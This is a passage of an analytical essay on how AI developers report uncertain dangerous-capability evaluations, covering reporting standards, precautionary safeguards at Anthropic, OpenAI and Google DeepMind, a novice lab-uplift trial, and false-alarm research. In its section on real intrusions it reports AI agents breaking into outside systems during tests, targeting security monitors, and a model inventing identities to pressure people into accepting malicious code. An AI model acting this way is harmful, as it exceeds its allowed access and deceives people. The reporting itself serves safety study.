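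Several of the criteria would help a reader detect a lean toward the worst case and correct for it. The developer should state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. It should name the model version it tested, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation methods, including limits on computing power. It should also report the uncertainty, the number of runs, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

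In an example answer by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer records in advance how it will interpret a test. It will treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. It will treat a score of 60% or more as only minor evidence that the model has them, and as a reason for further tests. This rule gives a low score more weight than a high one, but a reader who can see the rule and the score can draw a different conclusion.

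STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test well. It also doesn't yet cover uplift trials or red teaming. None of its 28 criteria directly addresses whether the developer leaned toward danger or safety, or by how much.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three system cards from spring 2025 with the standard, which all three researchers had helped write. They chose the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because those developers were among the most open at the time. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the criterion partly or fully, and for 8 of those, at least one card met it fully. No card even partly met the other seven, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and conditions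 that would prove the conclusions wrong. A reader trying to correct for a lean toward the worst case would most need the elicitation details and those conditions.

Each card did worse than these combined figures suggest. Gemini's best-documented test met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and Claude's met 11 of 23. All three developers used a version of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind left out human experts' scores and the other two left out confidence intervals. The cards are now old. They came out before STREAM, so the developers were not ignoring an existing standard.

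A missing detail can mislead readers about how much a model has improved. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the group behind the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. If so, its scores hid the difference between the two models, as a yes-or-no label can, even though nobody intended the report to lean either way.

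*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal for AI testing in general, presents a system that automatically collects published results and marks what is missing. The system covers 5,816 models and about 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did.

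A second measurement by someone else would be the most direct way to estimate a developer's lean, but Ghosh and colleagues found results from only one party for 98.2% of model-test pairs. When several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Some of that disagreement surely comes from differences in setup, but nobody can tell how much without knowing the settings.

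### What a decodable cautious report must disclose

If a developer wants to lean toward danger without destroying information, it has to publish enough for a reader to undo the lean:

- the testers' best estimate and its uncertainty, before anyone added a margin
- the size of each margin, the step at which it entered, and the reason for it
- the level of confidence needed to rule a capability out, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the results
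- the model version, safeguards, elicitation methods and computing budget behind the score
- for a label, the range of probabilities it covers and where this model falls within that range
- any change that executives made to the testers' conclusion, and any serious disagreement about it

For the trial with 120 novices, the developer could do most of this by publishing its best estimate, the interval and the 19% chance, followed by one sentence: "Before the trial we decided to require 90% confidence to rule out an uplift above 3, so we are treating the model as over the threshold."

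A report that meets these conditions includes everything a neutral report would. Leaning toward the worst case then changes only the headline and the classification, so supporters of the first and third positions have little left to disagree about.

Some of the details could help an attacker, especially in biology, where a description of the test may reveal which steps are hard. STREAM lets a developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the published report. The size of a margin is rarely sensitive, because a developer that publishes a warning has already told attackers that the model may be useful to them. Adding that the chance is 19% helps them little.

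## What precautionary classifications have bought and cost

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each added safeguards to a model they had not shown to be dangerous. Later evidence confirmed one of these precautionary classifications and overturned another.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. The company's policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people who have basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

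Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial that tested planning and involved no laboratory work. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
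| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, and everyone in the trial made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic nevertheless thought 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

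This was reasonable with so few participants. If the ±13 points are standard deviations and each group had nine members, there is about a 29% chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 and almost no chance it was above 5. If the ±13 points are standard errors, the chances are about 43% and 11%. Anthropic could have published probabilities like these next to the words "unable to rule out".

Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic had counted a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the 18 its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had managed and well below the level of concern, which was 27. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and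 thought it substantially increased the risk at some steps, though it also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Before it had these results, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company made this decision after launching Sonnet 3.7 because it wanted to have the protections ready early and start improving them. Its policy also left little choice once the results were unclear because, as Anthropic describes it, the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

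The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past a model's defenses. This and other testing found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic found ways to fix them. To keep thieves from copying the model, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

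Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* still called them a precaution. A year later, under a revised policy, the company stated without qualification that Mythos 5.1 could help with known biological and chemical weapons. By then it had been running its classifiers for 16 months.

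### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In June 2025, before OpenAI had classified any model as High in biology, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected its coming models to reach that level. The company said it would not "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough.

A month later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software, as High. It admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had been "on the cusp", and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if none looked important alone. This is a good reason to compare each model with a fixed threshold as well as with its predecessor, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT agent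 had crossed the threshold.

The test results didn't settle the matter either. On 350 questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory instructions, it did better than any of them but worse than the median expert. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, and the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. OpenAI asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could lead someone with some experience to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

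Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company couldn't say for sure that the model could enable a novice, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The safeguards included refusals, systems that flagged suspicious requests, and expert review of those requests. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence.

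In August OpenAI applied the same classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5, in almost the same words. In 2026 it also gave the High label to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its quick "Instant" models to receive it in either biology or cybersecurity.

Some later evidence suggests that GPT-5 was useful in a laboratory. OpenAI and a biosecurity start-up, Red Queen Bio, had the model improve a standard DNA-copying procedure over several rounds of experiments. However, the High threshold is about novices, and a model that gives good suggestions to professionals may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

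### A warning that Google DeepMind withdrew

Google DeepMind made a similar decision in August 2025. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model knew enough about some weapons scenarios to reach the company's alert threshold, but that the company needed "more detailed study" to determine whether it had also reached the Critical Capability Level. In the meantime, the company blocked dangerous answers, monitored use, restricted abusive accounts and tested how well these measures worked.

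Google DeepMind was at first unable to rule out that Deep Think was at the critical level. Three months later, it reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had confirmed the model was not at that level.

The same report shows why such corrections need an outside check. Google DeepMind placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, although Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher on a set of questions about laboratory work. Between the two classifications, the company had rewritten its policy, changing the critical level from a large increase in someone's ability to cause mass casualties to the additional harm expected in particular scenarios. The new definition may well be better, but a reader can't tell how much of the lower classification came from evidence about the models and how much from the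 new definition. The company still kept its biology safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro.

### Novices in a laboratory

All three companies worried that a model could guide an untrained person through work that normally takes years to learn. Until 2026, almost nobody had tested this with real equipment. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and basic procedures and saw no uplift, partly because the people without Claude also did surprisingly well.

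*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals and a full laboratory, but no instructions. Staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

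The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The group with models did better on the other measures. In the cell task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the later tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose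 this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

These results bear directly on the 2025 classifications because the trial included Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. If we treat the pooled estimate as lognormal, there is about a 13% chance that the models at least doubled success on a typical task and about a 1% chance that they at least tripled it. A safety team with a threshold of 3 and a cutoff of 4.8%, like the one in the earlier example, would add safeguards after the planning trial and, if it took this trial's result at face value, could then remove them.

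The trial's null result warrants some caution because it rules out a very large effect more convincingly than a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks. Actual success rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

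Even a precise null result would apply only to the models participants used. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to an organizer's account in METR (2026). Some participants also failed for reasons specific to the mid-2025 models, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make fewer such errors, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

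Uplift could also rise without a new model if people learn to use existing ones better. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a separate study of computer-based biology problems, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but that the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

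The gap between 4.16 on a screen and about 1.4 in a laboratory also suggests that Anthropic's planning trial overstated how much Opus 4 could help a novice in practice. Plans have since improved. *Section 2*, an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, records an average of 4.3 critical failures per virology plan with that model, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody knows yet whether people with the newer model would also do better in the laboratory.

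The trial took a team of four more than a year of work, and the results appeared nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. METR concludes that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards also take months to develop. If a company releases a model first and tests it later, a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable as long as the company can still tighten the safeguards. METR makes an exception for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them.

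### Astra

OpenAI's precaution over Astra in August 2026 is the case that later evidence confirmed. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that Critical cyber capability could not be ruled out. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can invent and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

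The evidence on September 1 was much stronger. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts had it attack a hardened browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file.

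OpenAI had therefore tightened its controls 25 days before it was sure the model needed them. If it had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker rules.

The precaution caused only part of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the doubts about Astra, and an earlier incident in which OpenAI's own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks in response to the incident, so most of that pause should not be attributed to the precaution.

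### Real intrusions

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company's systems while attempting a cyber evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since shut down.

OpenAI had classified Sol as High, and its policy requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Based on later testing, the company believes that the safeguards it already used for customers, which were not in place during the test, would have prevented the intrusion. In a simulation of the same situation without those safeguards, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did.

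This is probably the best argument in the record for erring on the side of caution. If OpenAI had treated Sol as possibly Critical, it would have had to protect the model more strongly inside the company. But isolating the test better would have worked just as well whatever the model's classification, and a developer can disconnect a model from the internet without overstating its abilities.

Other organizations had similar failures that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. An article published by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu describes another case, at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities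 to pressure people into accepting malicious code in a public software project.

Criminals were also using AI more. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and it thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

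The rise shows that worry about cyber misuse was justified, but it is weak evidence about whether any one classification was right. Attacks that use familiar methods fall far short of the Critical definition. Safeguards on Astra also can't stop someone who has downloaded a different model, though account monitoring may help against resold access.

### What the safeguards cost

The clearest published figure comes from OpenAI, which estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. A training test that needs $1 million of such computing would therefore cost about $1.2 million. Monitoring is expensive because the system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless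 they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The effect of delays is harder to quantify. OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18 and restarted on August 28. Some smaller runs were still on hold in September.

Critics of precaution care most about its burden on legitimate users, which is also the least well measured of its drawbacks. Anthropic expected its biology classifiers to block harmless requests only in "a narrow range of traffic" and to add "moderate" computing costs. Neither phrase is precise enough to give a value for C, the cost of needless safeguards, in the cutoff formula. Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while remaining safe, and that it sometimes refused harmless requests. But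 the company didn't attribute this to the biology safeguards, and a general change in the model's training could explain it.

Precautionary limits are likely to hurt people with ordinary questions. In virology, immunology and genetic engineering, for example, OpenAI trains its models to give the general public an overview but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments, so a student asking about a failed experiment gets less help. Developers can reduce this harm by making exceptions. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers' restrictions after checking their organization, security and record, and OpenAI planned something similar for vetted institutions.

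Defenders bore some of the burden of OpenAI's precautions with Astra. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted, including long tasks unrelated to security. It gave the model's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other defenders later. These limits were in place while attacks were increasing, so a false alarm in cybersecurity can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

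Better evidence is cheap by comparison. According to METR's account, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology questions. METR proposes running such a trial about twice a year, which would cost about $4 million annually at the same price. Developers could share that cost, and they would learn whether their biology safeguards were worth the burden on everyone else.

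### What the early start was worth

No developer has shown that a precautionary safeguard stopped a biological attack, and doing so would be hard. But the companies demonstrably gained practice. Anthropic found and fixed jailbreaks while the stakes were probably still low. OpenAI put early versions of its biology safeguards on models such as o3, which it had rated below High, and used the experience to improve how its staff reviewed suspicious requests.

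OpenAI's cyber safeguards improved in the same way. The company first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and strengthened the protections with each later release. On its set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Better training methods account for some of this improvement. A company that had started only in September would have had those methods too, but not the seven months of watching people try to get around its defenses.

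This benefit came almost entirely from cautious action rather than cautious wording. Anthropic committed to protecting its next model before it had any results. OpenAI protected o3 while saying that it was below the threshold, and Google DeepMind kept its safeguards after withdrawing the warning. None of them inflated a test score. Anthropic published an uplift of 2.53, below its own threshold, and still took precautions. These decisions are closer to the third position, a neutral estimate with a cautious rule for acting, than to a report that leans toward the worst case.

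They did not include a probability. OpenAI used nearly the same sentence for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, so readers could not tell whether the company had become more worried in between.

OpenAI's August 7 announcement helped in one respect, by giving governments and software companies 25 days' notice that a model with Critical cyber abilities might be coming. A neutral statement with a probability would have given them the same notice.

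## Whether repeated warnings cost credibility

OpenAI's early notice about Astra could only help people who believed it. Critics of conservative reports argue that if a developer keeps warning of dangers that never appear, people will stop listening. Weather forecasters have the same worry, and much of the best evidence comes from studies of their warnings.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used casualties from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with higher and lower shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in this share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. False alarms and earlier warnings had effects of about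 equal size, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

This is the critics' strongest evidence because it measures deaths, but it doesn't show that anyone ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of each storm what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but their sense of how common false alarms were didn't match their county's record. People can hardly lose faith over false alarms they haven't noticed, so the false-alarm rate may partly reflect some other difference between counties.

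A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people had taken protective action. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude. About 58% said they would be more likely to heed the next warning, though 44% said they would be more critical of it. The survey relied on people's own accounts, and an effect was harder to detect because most counties had similarly high rates. But *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 residents of a Japanese prefecture during a 2023 storm, also found no significant effect. People who thought warnings were often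 false were about as likely to act as everyone else.

False alarms therefore seem to reduce people's response in some places but not in others. One explanation is that it depends on whether people know why the alarm went off. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) says research generally finds that people still respond as long as they understand the basis for a warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that agencies can reduce skepticism by being open. Sirens don't give people a reason for the warning, and in Carnation, Washington, dam sirens have repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident there told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore," so next time she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

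### Adding a probability

Forecasters can try to keep people's trust by issuing fewer false alarms or by saying how likely the danger is. LeClerc and Joslyn tested both approaches in an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) and described in more detail in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

The results cover 354 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer program recommended salting once the chance passed a threshold, which LeClerc set at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% for different groups. Half of these groups also saw the probability of a freeze.

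| Advice | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance (1 = advice made no difference) | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 20%, no probability | 2.42 | 1.11 | $1,050 |
| Threshold of 30%, no probability | 2.69 | 1.10 | $1,033 |
| Threshold of 20%, with probability | 2.83 | 1.20 | $991 |

Raising the threshold to 30% cut false alarms from 29 to 18 but had no statistically significant effect on compliance, decisions or trust. Adding the probability significantly improved compliance and decisions. The evidence that it increased trust is weaker. The rise from 2.42 to 2.83 in this comparison was not statistically significant, though trust was significantly higher when LeClerc compared everyone who saw probabilities with everyone who saw only advice.

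The group with a 10% threshold most resembles the readers of a conservative report. Its program recommended salting on 56 of the 60 nights, and 38 of those recommendations were false alarms. Adding the probability lowered the expected cost from $1,084 to $1,028, but trust rose only from 2.29 to 2.38 and compliance hardly changed. A probability may help readers make better decisions despite an overcautious label without making them trust the label much more.

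Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a clearer advantage for probabilities. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game, choosing each time between paying a fixed cost (25 tokens for some players, 75 for others) and risking a loss of 100. Without a forecast, the same choice was always the better bet for each player. Forecasts mattered most when they favored the other choice, which Bolton and Katok call the siren action.

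When the siren action was right and the cost was high, players who saw only a probability took it 88% of the time, compared with 62% for players who saw only a recommendation. When the cost was low, the figures were 94% and 68%. Players who saw both did nearly as well as those who saw only the probability. By my calculation from the published estimates, each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds of heeding the next siren by about 5% when players saw a probability and about 9% when they saw only a recommendation.

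In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok told some players exactly how they had worked out the recommendation, but this did not make up for leaving out the probability. Similarly, a developer's explanation of how it classifies models may not make up for withholding its estimate.

### A warning people hear only once

Both experiments gave people dozens of forecasts with quick feedback, but a developer may issue only a few serious warnings a year. Another experiment by LeClerc comes closer to that situation. During the same kind of salting task, 286 students faced a single night when the temperature might fall to 0°F. A special treatment was worth buying if the chance of that was at least 17%.

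| Chance of extreme cold | Bought treatment: saw the probability | Bought treatment: saw only the forecast temperature | Bought treatment: saw the odds compared with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 28% | 41% |
| 17% | 17% | 38% | 65% |
| 24% | 18% | 74% | 91% |
| 31% | 29% | 83% | 91% |

People who saw the probability of extreme cold did worst when it was high enough to justify buying the treatment. Even at 31%, almost twice the cutoff, fewer than a third of them bought it. People who saw how much likelier extreme cold was than usual, for example 13.5 times, bought the treatment much more often, but many also bought it when the risk was too low to justify it.

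This is a serious problem for the neutral report, because people may dismiss a 19% chance that a model exceeds a capability threshold. LeClerc did not test a probability together with advice for the rare night. Bolton and Katok's results suggest that the combination would help, since their players followed it well, but those players had plenty of practice.

A tornado warning also expires within the hour, while an AI warning may never be proved right or wrong. An uneventful year is therefore only weak evidence that an AI warning was mistaken.

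Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or alarmist. If it is honest, 19% of the models it flags are over the threshold, and if it is alarmist, only 2% are. The developer flags five models, and all five prove harmless. This would happen 35% of the time with an honest developer (0.81⁵) and 90% of the time with an alarmist one (0.98⁵), so the reader should lower the chance that the developer is honest from 50% to 28%. But if only half of the dangerous models would have been discovered, five warnings with no danger discovered should lower it only to 39%.

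An honest developer loses some credibility through bad luck, though more slowly than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on this problem, proposes collecting detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them, instead of "denouncing any unmet danger". Readers can do this only if the warnings include probabilities. About two in ten warnings given at 19% should come true, but readers cannot score "we cannot rule it out", even if a developer writes it ten times.

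### From GPT-2 to 2026

Critics have accused AI developers of raising false alarms since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fluent paragraphs. The company held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as mass-produced fake news, and published a much smaller one. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while making the work harder for other scientists to reproduce. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

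GPT-2 is a weaker example of a false alarm than many people think. OpenAI called its decision to hold back the full model an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. Because the company released the model in stages over nine months, we also can't know what would have happened if it had published everything on the first day. But OpenAI had little evidence of danger and gave no probability, so readers had to guess how worried it was. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* says its author has often heard people ask whether AI safety people cried wolf over an early GPT model. It warns against rushing to deny this, because a denial implies that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful.

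Later critics questioned developers' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means shaping the rules to suit oneself by burdening smaller rivals. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people who wanted regulatory capture were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get rid of open models.

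The dispute intensified in September 2026, after an Anthropic whistleblower said AI could kill everyone by 2030. According to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the worries "made up", and the US president and Chinese authorities also dismissed them as fearmongering.

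People who think the warnings are sincere can point out that Sam Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity in 2015, years before OpenAI had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks partly by noting that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A whistleblower also has little to gain from making a former employer's products look impressive. The critics have interests of their own, since a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales and Meta was giving its models away.

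All of this is evidence about motives, and a sincere developer can still exaggerate. Criticism of its wording is more useful. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reviews research on whether models "scheme", or secretly pursue their own goals. It argues that almost all the papers use language implying that current models already do this, though many of the researchers may privately worry only about future ones. It says that a striking anecdote can illustrate a worst case, but that researchers should measure how often the behavior occurs and whether others can reproduce it. A developer can answer this criticism by publishing the rate, but it can do little to prove its sincerity in words.

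### When danger sells

Investors have reason to believe a cautious profit figure because it usually makes the company look worse. There are exceptions, such as Microsoft's hidden reserves, but companies rarely promote themselves by reporting low profits.

A report of a dangerous capability can also impress customers. A developer that says its model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software is telling security companies, governments and investors that the model is extremely good at software. The warning may still be true, and it may bring lawsuits and attention from regulators, but readers can't treat it as an admission against the developer's interest.

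The charge that warnings are marketing is stronger for some dangers than for others. Attacking software takes nearly the same skills as writing and defending it, which are among the main things customers pay for. There is no comparable market for helping untrained people grow viruses, although drug companies may well pay for a model that understands laboratory work. Readers therefore have more reason to suspect exaggeration for marketing in a cyber warning than in a warning that a model could help novices misuse biology.

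### Costly and cheap warnings

The standard view in economics, which goes back to Michael Spence's work of 1973, is that an interested party's signal is credible if it is too difficult or expensive for a pretender to copy. Economists call mere words "cheap talk" because anyone can say them.

An invented example shows how costly a warning has to be. Two developers can each delay a release to add safeguards. The publicity from doing so is worth $50 million to either one. Releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards would cost either one $400 million. The first developer thinks there is a 19% chance that its model is dangerous, and the second thinks the chance is 1% but would like the publicity. The delay is then worth this much to each:

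- worried developer: $50 million + 0.19 × $400 million = $126 million
- publicity seeker: $50 million + 0.01 × $400 million = $54 million

If the delay costs $80 million, only the worried developer will accept it, so readers can infer that the worry is real. If it costs $30 million, the worried and unworried developers will both delay, and readers learn nothing. If it costs $200 million, neither will delay. A delay is therefore informative only when it costs more than it is worth to the unworried developer but less than it is worth to the worried one. A larger publicity gain raises the cost needed to convince anyone.

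By this standard, withholding GPT-2 was a cheap warning. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up little revenue and got a great deal of attention. The pauses in OpenAI's training over Astra were much more expensive, though the company also had the Hugging Face incident to respond to. Safeguards that keep turning away paying customers are also a fairly good signal, but only if they block enough ordinary work to hurt the developer's business. Anthropic expected its biology classifiers to affect only a narrow range of requests, so it probably lost few customers because of them.

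Other measures are harder to interpret. A developer that offers a powerful model only to selected customers gives up some sales, but scarcity can also be good advertising. A large company may call for regulation that would cost it less than its rivals. A delay costs almost nothing if the model wasn't ready or the company lacked the computing power to serve it. Outsiders usually can't see these things, so they may think a delay cost the company more than it did.

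Developers can also make a warning credible by making a public commitment that would damage their standing if they broke it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes this method, called tying hands, as a way for a government with powerful AI to reassure its rivals. A reputation for restraint makes the commitment more believable. A developer does something similar when it publishes in advance the probability at which it will delay a release. According to the paper, such promises are probably not enough on their own, because a state with a decisive lead might stop caring about its reputation. A developer far ahead of its competitors might also stop caring.

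The least wasteful way to be believed is to offer evidence that others can check. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents that advertise their skills to one another. It proposes that each claim come with a success rate and details of the test behind it, including the date and number of samples, because a false claim is hard to support with results that others can reproduce. If a government institute repeats a developer's cyber test and gets the same score, the developer's commercial interest in the result no longer matters much. The score still wouldn't show how likely anyone is to misuse the model, so readers would have to take the developer's wider claims about harm partly on trust.

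### When reassurance fails

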